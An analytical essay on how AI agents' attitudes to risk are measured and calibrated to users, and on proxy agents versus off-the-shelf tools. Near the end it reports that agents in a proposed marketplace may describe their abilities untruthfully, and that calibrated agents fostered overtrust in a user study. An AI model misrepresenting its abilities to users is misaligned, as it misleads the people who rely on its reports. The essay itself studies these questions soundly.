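Models that can't stop to calculate seem to be more cautious. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, made twelve models choose between investment portfolios by producing a single letter, with no reasoning beforehand. They assumed that a model values a portfolio at

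$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2),$$

where $\mu$ is its expected return in per cent, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that return, and $\beta$ measures risk aversion. A risk-neutral model would have a $\beta$ of zero. All twelve had a positive $\beta$, and the highest was almost four times the lowest.

Such differences can change which portfolio a saver gets. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another has an expected return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. For GPT-4o mini, with a $\beta$ of 0.004, the first is worth 4.5 and the second 6. For GPT-4o, with a $\beta$ of 0.007, they are worth about 4.1 and 3. A saver whose agent switched from one of these OpenAI models to the other would get the other portfolio, even though neither the saver nor the agent's operator had made any decision about risk.

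The result doesn't contradict the drift towards neutrality, because Buchanan and Foster mostly used older models and measured a first reaction. They also found that the reaction depends partly on things that shouldn't matter. Adding a clearly inferior third portfolio often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

Poker is a test of risk attitude that is less like an exam question. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six copies of the same model play each other in 30 sessions of 100 hands. GPT-5.4 chose to enter about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, entered between 18% and 23%. Most models kept their style against different models. Most also played fewer hands as the cost of entering rose, but Gemini hardly changed.

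These differences are large and consistent, but the number of hands a player enters also depends on how well it judges its cards. A model that overrates a pair of sevens will look bold. The poker results are therefore better evidence that models have persistent habits under uncertainty than evidence of their attitudes to risk.

### Changing the default

Developers can change a model's attitude by *fine-tuning* it, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, towards a nearly neutral $\beta$ of 0.0001 and, separately, towards a more cautious 0.0045. The two versions had values of 0.000087 and 0.00456 on portfolios they had not been trained on. The paper reports that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals, but they fall just outside the intervals calculated from its own standard errors. The differences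 are too small to matter to an investor. Nobody has shown that a model trained on portfolios in this way would be equally cautious about missing a flight.

Describing an attitude in the prompt is easier than retraining the model, but less precise. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) tested a larger Llama model with eight personas that had different attitudes to risk. The model played a foraging game in which richer places had more predators, and it had to learn the danger from experience. Its risk-taking increased in the intended order across all eight personas.

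An agent can miss finer distinctions between attitudes to risk. In *AlphaAgents* (Zhao, Garber and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the investment company BlackRock prompted GPT-4o to pick shares for different kinds of investor. One agent advised a risk-averse investor to sell a company's shares and a risk-neutral one to buy them. But the advice for a risk-seeking investor was almost identical to the advice for a risk-neutral one, so the researchers dropped the risk-seeking setting. A user who asked such an agent to take more risk would have got advice suited to a risk-neutral investor without knowing it.

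### Finding out how cautious someone is

A prompt or training target is only as good as the information it is based on. Clatterbuck and colleagues divide calibration into three steps: elicit judgements or behaviour from the user, model the attitude to risk they reflect, and use that model to choose actions the user will approve of. They match each of three learning methods to the kind of evidence it needs.

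| Method | What the agent learns from | Example for a traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | What the user has actually done | The last ten bookings |
| Prompting | What the user says about themselves | "I hate tight connections" |
| Preference modelling | Which of several options the user prefers | A choice between two itineraries |

Imitation uses real decisions, so the evidence is relevant, but the agent may infer too much from them, as it might from Ana's insurance renewals. Prompting works only if people know their own attitude and can describe it, and models tend to apply instructions too widely. An agent that learned "play it safe" from a conversation about airports might apply it to a pension. Preference modelling helps people who can't describe what they want but recognise it when they see it. But it takes effort, and people find it hard to judge between options that are almost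 equally good.

Modelling people's risk preferences usually means asking them to choose between lotteries. Clatterbuck and colleagues advised against this in 2024, relying heavily on Holt and Laury's 2014 review, which found little evidence that people who are cautious in one kind of lottery task are cautious in another. For example, people are much more risk-averse when they sell lottery tickets than when they buy them. Large imaginary stakes also make people look bolder than they are.

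The most damaging finding in the review is that different methods of measuring risk attitude rank people differently. If Kate comes out as more cautious than Nate in one task and less cautious in another, an agent can't correct the results to work out which of them to book the safe restaurant for. It could correct them if every method made people look 20% too bold.

Asking people a much simpler question, how willing they are to take risks in general, seems to work better. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans to rate their willingness from 0 to 10. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, the ratings gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's overall willingness to take risks. Facts such as whether someone smoked and how many traffic offences they had committed also predicted that willingness, as well as how they behaved in experiments with real money.

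People's attitudes to risk in different parts of life, such as driving, health and money, had correlations of about 0.5, so differences in their caution on the road account for only about a quarter of the variation in their caution with money. A single underlying trait explained around 60% of the variation across all the areas. A user's answer to the general question is therefore a sensible starting point for an agent, but the agent still has a lot to learn about each kind of decision.

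The scale is also crude. If Dana answers 3, her agent can infer that she is fairly cautious, but not whether a 70% chance of finishing by Friday is enough to promise that date. Clatterbuck and colleagues would therefore start from a broad class of users and let the agent adjust within one domain at a time. They also consider a default based on demographic averages, such as more caution for women, but warn that this would stereotype people.

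### Choices against descriptions

Ellis and Huang compared two of these sources of evidence in 2026. Their analysis covers 267 American adults, who first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, with their earlier answers on the screen. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to check the agents' predictions.

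One agent received only a person's first 13 choices, and another received only the person's written instructions. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.5. A bonus depended on one randomly chosen decision, either the person's own or an agent's, so people had a reason to choose honestly and write clear instructions.

| What the prediction used | Share of later choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
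| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, in a standard economic model | 75% |

The agent did three percentage points better with past choices than with written instructions, a small but statistically significant difference. Two choices worked as well as the instructions if they came from harder pairs of lotteries or from pairs designed to reveal Allais-type patterns. In the easy pairs, one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payoff, so nearly everyone made the same choice and the agent learned little from it.

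The instructions did worse mainly because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote instructions from the same 13 choices, its instructions predicted about as well as the choices themselves. They averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" far more often, while Claude more often used "expected" and "value". Someone who tells an agent to go for the highest chance of winning hasn't given it the information it needs about how much extra money would make up for a lower chance.

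Choices helped most with people whose attitudes fit expected utility badly. Among people who showed no Allais-type patterns, the two agents did about equally well. Each additional pattern, up to a maximum of four, lowered accuracy by about 4.1 points with instructions and 2.6 points with choices. A person who simply likes high averages can say so in a sentence. It is much harder to explain a willingness to pay a lot to turn a 99% chance into certainty but very little to turn a 10% chance into 11%.

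The choices predicted better for 46% of people, the instructions predicted better for 28%, and it made no difference for the rest. People couldn't tell which group they were in. When Ellis and Huang asked them to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56% of those for whom it mattered picked the better one, which is not significantly different from guessing. Most chose the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong.

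When an agent has both a person's choices and their instructions, it matters which it follows, because the two led to different predictions in a quarter of cases. In those cases, an agent with both followed the instructions 67% of the time if it ran on Claude, but only 49% of the time in a similar test with GPT-5.4. Each pair had only two options, so one of the predictions had to be right. The overall scores imply that, for Claude, the prediction from the choices was right in about 56% of these conflicts. Claude therefore favoured people's instructions even though their choices were a slightly better guide. Users should at least know whether their agent favours their instructions or their choices.

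### How much of the pessimism survives?

The experiment weakens two conclusions that Clatterbuck and colleagues reached in 2024. They expected lottery choices to be a poor basis for calibration, but an agent learned more from a handful of them than from a written description. They also doubted that any fixed theory of risk would be adequate, and expected systems that learn without one to do better. In Ellis and Huang's data, a standard model built on expected utility did as well as a leading AI system.

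But the conditions were unusually favourable. Real money was at stake, the session lasted 27 minutes on average, and the later lotteries closely resembled the earlier ones. The 2014 review mainly showed that answers don't carry over from one kind of task to another, which this experiment didn't test. The result fits Clatterbuck and colleagues' advice to developers who insist on preference modelling, which was to stay within one domain and keep the questions close to real decisions. A travel agent could follow that advice by asking about two real itineraries that the traveller is about to choose between, which would be much more informative than asking about coin tosses.

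The experiment also didn't compare choices with the general question, which people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. People wrote instructions about lotteries, which is harder than picking a number, so the poor result for instructions doesn't show that the general question would do worse than choices.

Information about the person improved the agent's accuracy only modestly. Out of 13 choices, an agent that knew nothing about the person got about 8.5 right on average. Instructions raised this to 9.2 and past choices to 9.6. It's unclear how much better any agent could do, because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice, and the experiment didn't measure how consistent its participants were.

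An agent also gets credit for predicting its user's mistakes, such as choosing the worse lottery after misreading it. Kate may want an agent that shares her caution but not her mistakes, and a test that counts matches gives credit for both.

### AI copies of individuals

With enough information about a person, an agent might be able to answer almost any question as they would. Researchers call an agent built to do this a *digital twin*. Many twins rely on Twin-2K-500, a collection of more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that its basic twins predict answers with an average accuracy of 71.7%. People's own earlier answers predict their later ones with about 82% accuracy, so the twins are about 88% as accurate. The twins reproduce about half of the behavioural effects the researchers looked for.

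Those figures don't show how much of the accuracy comes from knowing the individual. In the tests for *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with a full personal history were 74.8% accurate across 164 measures, compared with 73.4% for a model with no information about the person and 62.9% for random answers. Most of the improvement over random answers therefore came from knowing what people in general are like. The correlation between twins and their originals was only about 0.2, so the twins were poor at predicting who would score higher than whom.

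The twins also varied less than the real people did on 154 of the 164 measures, and they tended to be more rational and better informed. This is a problem for matching attitudes to risk, because Kate's twin is likely to resemble Nate's, and both may lean towards the average-maximising choice that newer models make by default.

Other twins have done better. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built copies of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation 0.59. Accuracy here includes partial credit for near misses, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 83%. The correlation is more useful for calibration, and it is about three times as high as in the American tests, though the questions were different.

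Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe copies that Joon Sung Park and colleagues made from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. These copies matched people's answers to a social survey 83% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. In economic games, which are closer to handling a user's money, the figure fell to 66%. A copy may therefore predict its user's survey answers better than it predicts how the user would spend.

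### Can users tell whether an agent matches them?

One safeguard is to let people correct the agent until they are satisfied. Twelve people in Britain did this in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), a study of household energy decisions. Each person filled in a survey, and a language model used their answers to write a description of them. In an interview of about an hour, they corrected the description, compared the agent's answers with their own, and revised the description again where the answers differed. Later, the people and their agents separately answered questions about new situations.

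Ten of the twelve strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. Results were more mixed in the second survey, where some agents agreed with their users about nearly everything and others about almost nothing. People sometimes chose "neither", but the agents never did, and the agents expressed strong opinions more often. The agents' answers also differed less from one another than the people's did. The agents matched their users best on questions where most people agreed, which is where knowing the individual matters least.

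Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants saw the agent improve on the examples in front of them, recognised details they had supplied, and wanted the agent to succeed because they had helped to make it. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. These changes make agreement easier to reach, but the agent hasn't necessarily learned anything about the person.

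With only twelve participants, the study can't show how common this is. Many of the questions were unfamiliar, so some people may have had no settled view for an agent to match. But the result fits Ellis and Huang's finding that people can't tell which of two agents predicts them better. Given both findings, a user's satisfaction is weak evidence of calibration.

One of the new situations, which the interviews hadn't covered, was a proposal to slow down electric car charging when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person was against. The agents mostly mentioned the benefits to the electricity grid, while the people worried that they might need the car in a hurry. A developer could detect such a difference by having the agent predict a user's answers to questions it hasn't seen, then showing the user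 those predictions alongside their own answers. Fell's participants never saw that comparison, so a driver who approved of the agent in the interview would have discovered the difference only when they needed the car and it wasn't charged.

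## How do the answers combine into different views of alignment?

The developer of that driver's agent could question him further and try to make the agent imitate him better. Or the developer could stop trying to imitate him, build several agents with known habits, and let him choose one that always keeps enough charge for an emergency. Both approaches try to align an agent with its user, but they rest on different ideas of what the agent is for.

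### What the agent's structure makes possible

Clatterbuck and colleagues identify four choices about how an agent is built and sold. The developer can fit it to one person or sell it ready-made. The user may have a single agent or a choice of several. The agent may remember past dealings or start afresh each time. The last choice is the conditions under which the developer may end the relationship.

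A fitted agent can act as its user would, but it has almost no track record because nobody else uses the same one. If a fitted travel agent makes its user miss 2% of flights, the user has a 55% chance of missing none in 30 trips. At a rate of 6%, that chance is still 16%, so the user can't learn much from 30 trips about which agent they have. If a ready-made agent books 10,000 similar trips for its many users, the observed rate of missed flights will usually be within 0.3 percentage points of the true rate.

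Users who can choose among several agents have a form of control that doesn't depend on any agent understanding them, because they can switch if they dislike one. But switching is easy only when the agents know little about their users. Someone who has spent a year correcting an agent to suit them loses that work by leaving, so their threat to leave weakens as the agent's fit improves.

Without memory, an agent can't learn its user's habits, but it also can't drift from the behaviour its developer tested. Memory also affects how boldly an agent can act. An agent that accepts a favourable coin toss because it is one of a hundred has to know how many tosses it has made and how much money is left. If it forgets each toss, it can't tell whether the next one is part of a long series or a single gamble.

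The same example shows why it matters who can end the relationship. A series of a hundred tosses has a 7% chance of an overall loss, but the chance is 38% if the developer withdraws the agent after ten. A developer can also in effect withdraw an agent by replacing its underlying model. Every user may then have an agent with a different attitude to risk, which the old track record doesn't describe.

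### The proxy agent

Dana's email assistant illustrates the view that an agent should resemble its user. The assistant has reason to defer to her caution, both because it represents her and because she values caution partly for its own sake. For it to do so, the developer has to calibrate it to her level of caution, and it probably needs a long memory to stay calibrated.

Clatterbuck and colleagues call this combination a *proxy agent*. Their human examples are public-relations representatives and the executors of estates.

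A proxy is predictable if users know themselves and the agent fits them well. Errors in the two add up. Suppose a user can predict 80% of their own choices between two options, and the agent matches 74% of those choices, as it did when Ellis and Huang gave it people's past decisions. If the errors are unrelated, the user correctly predicts the agent when both are right or both are wrong, which happens

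$$0.8 \times 0.74 + 0.2 \times 0.26 \approx 64\%$$

of the time. Even the 74% is flattering, because it includes easy questions, on which the agent was right 99% of the time. On the hard pairs, and on those designed to reveal Allais-type patterns, it was right about 70% of the time.

### The off-the-shelf tool

Suppose another agent invests Dana's pension and so serves her only as a tool. If she is cautious with her savings only because she wants enough to live on, the developer can study which attitude to risk best achieves that. It can then adopt an attitude that some outside standard requires, or choose one from a reasonable range. Neither option requires detailed knowledge of Dana, so the developer can sell the same few agents to everybody, test them thoroughly and publish the results. This is the *off-the-shelf tool*, which resembles the short menu of funds in a workplace pension.

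The two packages give different meanings to the three demands on an aligned agent.

| | Proxy agent | Off-the-shelf tool |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The agent gets results in the way the user would | The agent gets good results by following best practice and evidence about what works |
| Control | The developer calibrates the agent to the user | The user makes an informed choice among agents with different attitudes to risk |
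| Predictability | The user knows themselves, and the agent fits them | The user can consult each agent's track record |

Neither version of control includes a way to stop the agent, so both packages need a veto as an addition.

For a menu of travel agents, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest publishing each agent's percentage of missed flights, the average time its users spent in airports and the spread of what they paid. They model this on the American rules for workplace pension plans, which require plan operators to show savers an investment's returns over one, five and ten years, next to a market index and in a form that makes the options easy to compare.

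Such a record can be enough for a cautious traveller to choose between two agents without knowing what a risk function is. An agent that always booked the steady itinerary from the earlier example would report an average journey of 15.2 hours and none longer than 16. An agent that always booked the fast one would report an average of 14.4 hours, with 60% of journeys taking 20 hours.

### Which parts have to go together?

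Clatterbuck and colleagues expect design choices to cluster around these two packages, but they allow for other combinations. Most of the choices within a package are less closely linked than the grouping implies.

Deference doesn't require calibration. To defer to a user's attitude to risk, an agent needs some information about it, but that information doesn't have to come from training or memory. The user might state a limit for each task, or choose a ready-made agent that happens to suit them. Calibration doesn't require representation either. An audiologist fits a hearing aid to one person's ears, but the hearing aid is still a tool.

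As Dana's case showed, representing a user requires an agent to defer only on what other people will hold the user to. The agent has a stronger reason to defer if the user values caution for its own sake, but that depends on exactly what the user values. Someone who wants to live cautiously may care only about the decisions they make themselves. Even if the user values caution only as a means, overriding it may still be paternalistic.

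One combination within the tool package is inconsistent. If an outside standard requires exactly one attitude to risk, a developer can't offer a menu of attitudes, because all but one would break the standard. A menu makes sense on the permissive view, or if the required attitude depends on something like the saver's age. A strict version of the required view allows only a single fixed profile, so the user can only accept or reject the product.

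Answers from both sides can easily form a coherent view. For example, a traveller who hates wondering whether they will make a connection might use a booking agent purely as a tool, since no one learns anything about them from their itinerary. They value caution for its own sake and think the agent should respect that. But they pick a ready-made agent from a menu of three because its record shows hardly any missed connections, and it remembers nothing about them between trips. This view takes the tool and the menu from one side, and deference and the intrinsic value of caution from the other. Benefit means a journey without dread, control means choosing the agent and being able to cancel a booking, and predictability comes from the published record. The weakness of this view is that the menu may not include an agent that closely suits the traveller.

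Dana needs a different mixture because her email and pension should be handled differently. She could have one agent for each, or a single agent that defers to her when it makes promises and follows a fixed profile when it invests.

### Seven grades of developer influence

Clatterbuck and colleagues also arrange the possible designs in seven grades, from the least influence by the developer to the most:

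1. *Pure deference*: the agent tries to predict what its user would do, and does it.
2. *Deference with guardrails*: the agent copies its user's attitude to risk unless that attitude is unreasonable.
3. *Partly calibrated default*: the agent starts from the developer's setting and moves some way towards the user's.
4. *Demographic calibration*: the agent adopts an attitude that is common in a group to which the user belongs.
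5. *Menu*: the developer fixes the attitudes of several agents, and the user chooses one.
6. *Adjustment by domain*: the developer decides everything, but the agent may be more careful with a pension than with a restaurant table.
7. *One fixed profile*: the agent has the same attitude in every context, and there is only one agent to choose.

A ranking by how much say the user has would be slightly different, with the menu before demographic calibration. Someone with a menu can at least pick another agent, while someone whose agent goes by the average for women over 50 can't change that setting.

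The cautious traveller from the earlier example shows how much the grade matters. With a risk function of $r(p) = p^2$, they prefer the steady itinerary, as would anyone with an exponent above about 1.2. The fixed profile is risk-neutral, with an exponent of 1. Suppose the partly calibrated agent starts at the same exponent and its developer lets it move only as far as 1.1. Suppose also that the menu offers exponents of 1, 1.5 and 3, and the traveller picks 1.5.

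| Grade | Booking | Aligned on the proxy view? | Aligned on the tool view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure deference | Steady | Yes | Doubtful if the traveller cares only about hours and travels often |
| Partly calibrated default | Fast | No | Yes, if average time is what matters to them |
| Menu | Steady | Only partly, since the agent is bolder than they are | Yes, if they saw a clear track record first |
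| One fixed profile | Fast | No | On results perhaps, but they had no choice of agent |

Partial calibration does not change the booking here. The agent has learned that its user is cautious and has become more cautious itself, but at an exponent of 1.1 the fast itinerary still scores higher than the steady one (−14.89 versus −15.27), so the agent books the same flight it would have booked for a stranger. A developer could truthfully advertise that its agent adapts to each user, even though this user would see no difference.

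The menu does well partly because the steady itinerary is the right booking for a wide range of attitudes. If the fast itinerary's chance of taking six hours rises from 40% to 50%, the traveller still prefers the steady one, by −15.68 to −16.5. But the agent with an exponent of 1.5 books the fast itinerary, because it scores that one at −15.05 and the steady one at −15.49. A coarse menu leads to errors like this in close decisions, and a user who tested the agent only on easy decisions would miss them.

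Guardrails would change nothing for this traveller, since their caution is reasonable. They matter for someone like the driver who overtakes on blind bends.

### Sorting users into classes

To put users and ready-made agents together, Clatterbuck and colleagues propose starting with the general question about willingness to take risks, which people answer from 0 to 10. The answer places each user in one of five classes, each with its own agent. For international flights, the classes might look like this:

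| Answer | Class | Arrival at the airport |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours before |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours before |
| 4–6 | Average aversion (the default) | 3 hours before |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours before |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour before |

For each kind of task, someone also has to label the available actions from very safe to very risky. Experts could do this, or the developer could derive the labels from data. The agent for the most cautious class might judge each option only by the worst 5% of its possible outcomes.

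The design requires little effort from the user and avoids the false precision of a risk function that a developer has estimated from a few lottery choices. But it is crude at the boundaries between classes. A user who hesitates between 3 and 4 is unknowingly deciding whether to spend an extra hour at the airport before every international flight. Users also don't really choose their agent, because their answer assigns them one. Showing them what each class does before they answer would give them some control.

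Clatterbuck and colleagues treat the classes as a starting point. An agent may learn that its user is bolder about flights than their answer implied and adjust its bookings, as long as it doesn't apply that lesson to their investments. If a user's behaviour clashes badly with their answer, the system may move them to another class. After an unlucky result, the agent could tell the user how likely that result was and ask whether to keep making similar decisions.

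This learning undermines one advantage of the tool package. The published record describes the agent as the developer tested it, and the more the agent adapts to one user, the less useful the record is for predicting what it will do next. A developer could limit the problem by capping how much the agent can adapt within each class and reporting results for both ends of the permitted range.

### What users can set today

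Like Meta's Muse, the command-line version of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, lets users choose how much the agent may do. When OpenAI released it in April 2025, users could have it ask before every change, let it edit files freely but ask before running commands, or let it do both without asking.

These settings control an agent's autonomy, which is different from its caution about uncertain results. How often an agent asks permission for purchases doesn't determine whether it chooses the fast itinerary or the steady one. Automated investment services come closer to offering a setting for caution. They commonly ask customers how much loss they can tolerate and assign them a matching portfolio, much as the five classes would.

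The two kinds of setting can partly substitute for each other. If the user must approve every step, an agent with the wrong attitude to risk wastes their time but seldom their money. This may explain Fell's finding that all twelve participants in the British energy study initially preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission. Some could imagine giving it more independence as it earned their trust. Participants also had doubts about who would supply the agent and were wary of energy companies with interests of their own, a concern that no setting for caution would address.

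### Is the off-the-shelf tool the better choice?

Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards the off-the-shelf tool for technical and moral reasons. Their technical argument is that the most reliable information about people's attitudes to risk is coarse, so a system that sorts users into classes may do better than one that relies on learning alone. Their moral argument is that some users would choose reckless agents, that developers share responsibility for the harm those agents cause, and that we don't usually expect people who act for others to copy their clients' attitudes to risk.

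The argument from recklessness is sound, but it counts only against pure deference. Deference with guardrails also stops reckless drivers, and it leaves everyone else's agent calibrated to its user. Offering a menu of agents doesn't remove the problem either, because the developer must still decide which agents to include. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an investment agent that puts everything into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrencies, and they doubt that a responsible developer could sell it, even to a user who knew the odds.

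Responsibility is a better argument for the tool. A developer that hasn't tested how its agents behave is negligent, and it can test five profiles far more thoroughly than five million individual calibrations. Users who choose a profile after seeing its record also take on some responsibility for the risk. However, if courts came to treat well-calibrated agents as true proxies, developers might be tempted to build agents that copy their users, so that they could blame the users for the results and reduce their own legal liability.

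Developers also have a reason unrelated to the user to give an agent a fixed attitude to risk. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources could offer a failsafe, because a misaligned but cautious system would tend to prefer low-risk strategies. A developer that followed this suggestion might have to give its most risk-tolerant users an agent more cautious than they want.

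To make the tool package work in practice, developers must be able to fill the menu with agents that differ in their risk attitudes. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares models with people on identical tasks. The people ranged from strongly cautious to strongly aggressive, while the models clustered in a narrow part of that range. If developers simply offered today's models under different labels, they would therefore have little for people at either end. Developers can widen the range with prompts, and the eight personas in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* produced eight rising levels of risk-taking. But Zhao and colleagues had to drop their risk-seeking investment agent because it was nearly identical to the neutral one, so developers need to check that neighbouring classes differ.

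The labels also have to hold across tasks. Mikaelson and colleagues offer a way to check this. Their profile describes each model's average attitude to risk, how much that attitude shifts with the subject, and whether the model switches from gamble to sure thing abruptly or gradually. They first measured how each model handles bare numbers, and then how much a realistic story changed its choices. No story noticeably affected Claude Sonnet 5, and only the pension-fund scenario affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 5 became more cautious in nine of the thirteen scenarios. A label such as "mildly cautious" would therefore be much more informative about Sonnet than about Opus, though Opus may be the better agent for someone who wants it to treat a pension differently from a game.

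Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that an agent acting on a user's preferences might do well to switch gradually, as people do. This recommendation is doubtful, since people switch gradually partly because they answer the same question differently on different days, and few users would want an agent to reproduce that inconsistency.

An agent labeled cautious can still favor risk when a request takes a different form. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes an experiment with 25,920 calls to four models, from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. The models often chose the safer of two bets but, when asked separately what each was worth, put a higher price on the riskier one. A sales agent that behaved this way would pursue the safe customer lead but demand more money for the risky one. A user who had picked it for its caution would get a bold agent for some requests.

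These findings weaken the tool package, but most of them weaken the proxy package equally, because proxies run on the same models. Two other results from 2026 bear more directly on the choice between the packages, and they support opposite sides. Ellis and Huang showed that an agent can learn something useful about a person from as few as two well-chosen decisions, which makes calibration look easier than Clatterbuck and colleagues expected. But Ellis and Huang's participants couldn't tell which of two agents predicted them better, and Fell's participants trusted agents that often disagreed with them. This is a problem for proxies because their users have to judge the fit to know what to expect, while a tool's user can rely on a record that somebody else has checked.

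There is not yet enough evidence to conclude that people choose well from menus. Ellis and Huang's participants had no track records to consult, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether records would help. Nobody seems to have run the most useful comparison, which would give some users an agent from a risk class and others a calibrated one, then compare both the results and the users' satisfaction a year later. Clatterbuck and colleagues raise the possibility that some people would be happiest with an agent whose attitude to risk differs from their own. Until someone makes that comparison, the preference for tools is a reasonable bet for tasks with measurable results and many similar users, such as investing and booking travel. It is much weaker for an agent that speaks in its user's name, because a good average record does not help a client who has relied on an uncharacteristic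 promise.

### Who decides what is on the menu?

A menu also limits its users' freedom in a way that a good record can't make up for. Users choose among attitudes to risk, but the developer decides which attitudes to offer. Someone who finds all three pension agents too timid may have to manage the money alone. Excluding an attitude may be justified if it is reckless, but if it is merely unprofitable to support, the user loses some freedom for the developer's benefit.

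Clatterbuck and colleagues see a larger version of this problem. A few companies and models will probably dominate the market for agents, at least at first, so decisions that millions of people used to make separately may in effect pass to those companies. Voters can remove a president who takes more risks than they like, but they have no such power over a company's default settings. It may also be hard to find out what the agents did and why.

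The profiles also affect people who never chose them. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare the effect to traffic in Chicago, which sometimes moves 20 miles per hour over the limit, so careful drivers have to speed to keep up. If bold agents take flats and concert tickets as soon as they appear, cautious people may have to accept more risk or go without.

Fell's calibrated agents resembled one another more than their users did. If that is typical, a market full of proxies could concentrate decisions nearly as much as a menu, rather than spreading them out again as millions of different users' agents would in principle. Each user would still have the impression of having made their own decisions.

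More competition is another possible remedy. *Agentic Enterprise* (Narechania, Endert and Sinha, 2025) proposes a marketplace for businesses in which specialised agents offer different balances of risk and reward. New agents could enter easily, users would rate them after each task, and those that performed badly for many users would have to leave. One analyst could choose an agent that tries the newest forecasting model, and a colleague could choose one that uses proven methods. This would offer far more variety than three portfolios from one company.

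It would also bring back the problem of who may end the relationship. A rule that removes unpopular agents keeps the average quality high, but it can also remove an agent that suits a minority very well. Reliable information would also be hard to get, because agents in this market describe their own abilities, and Narechania and colleagues assume that they may do so untruthfully. Within weeks, ratings would expose an agent whose users keep missing flights, but they would take much longer to expose one that takes too much risk with pensions, since it might collect excellent ratings for years before the first bad market.
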